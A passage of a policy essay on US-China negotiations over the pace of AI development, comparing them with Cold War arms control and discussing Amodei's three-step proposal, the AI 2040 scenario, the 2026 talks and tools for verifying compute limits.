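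Parity was therefore only one of several changes between 1964 and 1972. Satellites had improved, the Soviet Union had new leaders, and Nixon's opening to China had given Moscow another reason to improve relations with Washington. Parity is also not always necessary for an agreement. The United States was far ahead in 1963, when it agreed with the Soviet Union and Britain to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect most violations from outside the other's territory, and the ban still allowed tests underground, so the Soviet Union could keep catching up.

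The comparison with AI is weakest on speed. The negotiations that produced the 1972 agreements lasted two and a half years, which is longer than the lead IFP hopes for in its best case. A few dozen hidden missiles would have made little difference in 1972, because each side could still have destroyed the other. But in AI, a few months of secret research might compound and put one of two evenly matched rivals far ahead.

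### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposes steps toward a common pace, starting with companies and ending with governments. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, report incidents, and check whether the company is keeping its commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this step whatever its rivals do.

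In the second step, companies in democracies would coordinate to set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support because of competition law. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

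The second step relies on the lead, which democracies would use up while China did not slow down. If the lead is eight months, as IFP estimates, and Chinese companies advance as fast as American ones do at full speed, democracies that delay their own progress by six months before reaching terms with China would have two months of lead left to bargain with. China would know this and could decide to wait. Starting all three steps at once would reduce the problem.

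Once the lead has closed, confidence would have to come from evaluators instead. Their work does not depend on who is ahead, so in principle they could work in both countries. But China would have to accept comparable access to its own companies, and each government would need to believe the other's evaluators. Amodei acknowledges that verifying compliance will be difficult.

The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, objects to a single coalition writing the rules, arguing that risks on the scale he describes require broader governance. It calls for a United Nations General Assembly process on AI verification, and for a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. It also says the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should help set the standards for testing.

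This objection matters for bargaining because it matches China's stated preference for the United Nations. A follower that did not help draft the rules may see them as dictated by the leader, particularly if the same coalition is tightening chip controls. But a body that includes every state would probably move slowly, and the great powers could still ignore it. Democracies might do better to draft standards early and leave the important numbers, such as the permitted pace, open to negotiation with China.

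### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a more ambitious plan as a detailed scenario, which the project presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments use a verified deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Governments also negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production.

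A lead of a few months could not provide a ten-year delay, so the plan depends on both countries slowing down. The lead mainly affects the terms of their agreement. Once they have agreed, keeping the delay in place depends on verification, whichever country would have been ahead.

Under the plan, both sides would have a great deal to lose by cheating. In the project's economic model, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, even with the limits in place. A follower that shares in that growth has less need to risk a secret project, though it would still have to believe that the leader was not running one.

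Verification would be hard to sustain for ten years. IFP estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a system that requires 100,000 chips when the deal begins would need only 100 three years later. Inspectors can find a facility with 100,000 chips from its power supply, but 100 chips could fit in an ordinary building. Limits on research would slow the fall in computing requirements, but they would be harder to check than limits on large data centres.

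A reader commenting on the project's announcement objects that the plan seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence and will treat relations with China accordingly. The reader doubts that politicians think this way, and adds that a government frightened enough to make such a deal would probably take over its AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands.

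The plan could still work after a government takeover. A government that owned the technology could make promises about it more directly, as with the bomb in 1946. But it might also be more tempted to use the technology for military advantage, which its rival would have reason to fear. With or without a takeover, the deal would have to last through several American elections, and a new president might see it as a gift to China.

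### Where the talks stand

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They had not announced any limit on how fast either country may develop AI.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first US-China dialogue on AI in New York in September. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent said he hoped to discuss protocols for shared risks such as runaway agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). He also said American laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, which suggests he saw the pace of research as their responsibility.

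Days later Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American text has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

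After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

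A lead matters relatively little on these subjects. Both countries benefit from a warning about an escaped swarm of agents, whichever of them built it. Even so, a government that reports an incident may reveal what its unreleased models can do, so the leader has some reason to report late or vaguely. The understanding on military AI is harder to check, since outsiders cannot see whether a person made a decision or just approved what a machine had recommended. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding, but a military would be tempted to drop human approval if it believed this was slowing it down in a battle.

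The talks are also a small test of whether pressure drives the follower away. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump and spoke in favour of coordination. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new restrictions could still strain relations. China risked little by discussing hotlines and human control. Asking it to slow its companies down while the United States restricted their chips would be a much harder test.

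### How ready verification is

Inspectors cannot yet verify that AI research is proceeding at a safe pace as reliably as satellites verified the number of missile silos. IFP recommends that government and industry set up a consortium to develop verification tools, try them on test hardware, and build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. It also recommends prizes for teams that find ways to defeat the tools before a foreign intelligence service does.

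Some of the methods are simple. A meter on a data centre's power supply can help distinguish training a model from running one, because large training jobs tend to draw more power and produce large, coordinated peaks. Nobody knows how well this would work against an operator that disguised its training. Modern chips can also report some facts about the code they run, and IFP thinks manufacturers could greatly improve this feature.

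Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of a company's computing jobs and compare the results with its records, much as a tax authority audits a few returns. If they checked 1 percent of all jobs and a forbidden project involved 300 of them, they would have about a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of those 300. But this works only for chips that inspectors know about, so intelligence agencies would have to search for the rest, as they did for hidden weapons during the Cold War.

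How easily inspectors can check a deal also depends on what it prohibits. A rule that a data centre may run existing models but not train new ones is comparatively simple to check. IFP says that a rule allowing training only to make models safer may be impossible to verify even in principle, because it depends on the purpose of the work. A complete stop may therefore be easier to verify than the moderate pace that Amodei and IFP prefer, though governments would find a stop harder to accept.

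Inspection can also put a lead at risk. Some verification tools give spies new ways into a data centre, and IFP accepts that a facility cannot yet be both fully verifiable and as secure as possible. The leader has more secrets to lose, so it may resist the close inspections that the follower needs. Mathematical proofs could in theory confirm what a computer has done without revealing anything else, but they still slow the computer too much for use on the largest models.

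The two countries could begin some of this work before they agree on any limits. IFP suggests that they discuss in their dialogue which tools each would accept, and whether they would inspect each other directly or rely on a third party. It warns that foreign governments may distrust American tools, but considers the work too urgent to wait for them to join. China would be more likely to trust a power meter or a chip that its own engineers had taken apart.
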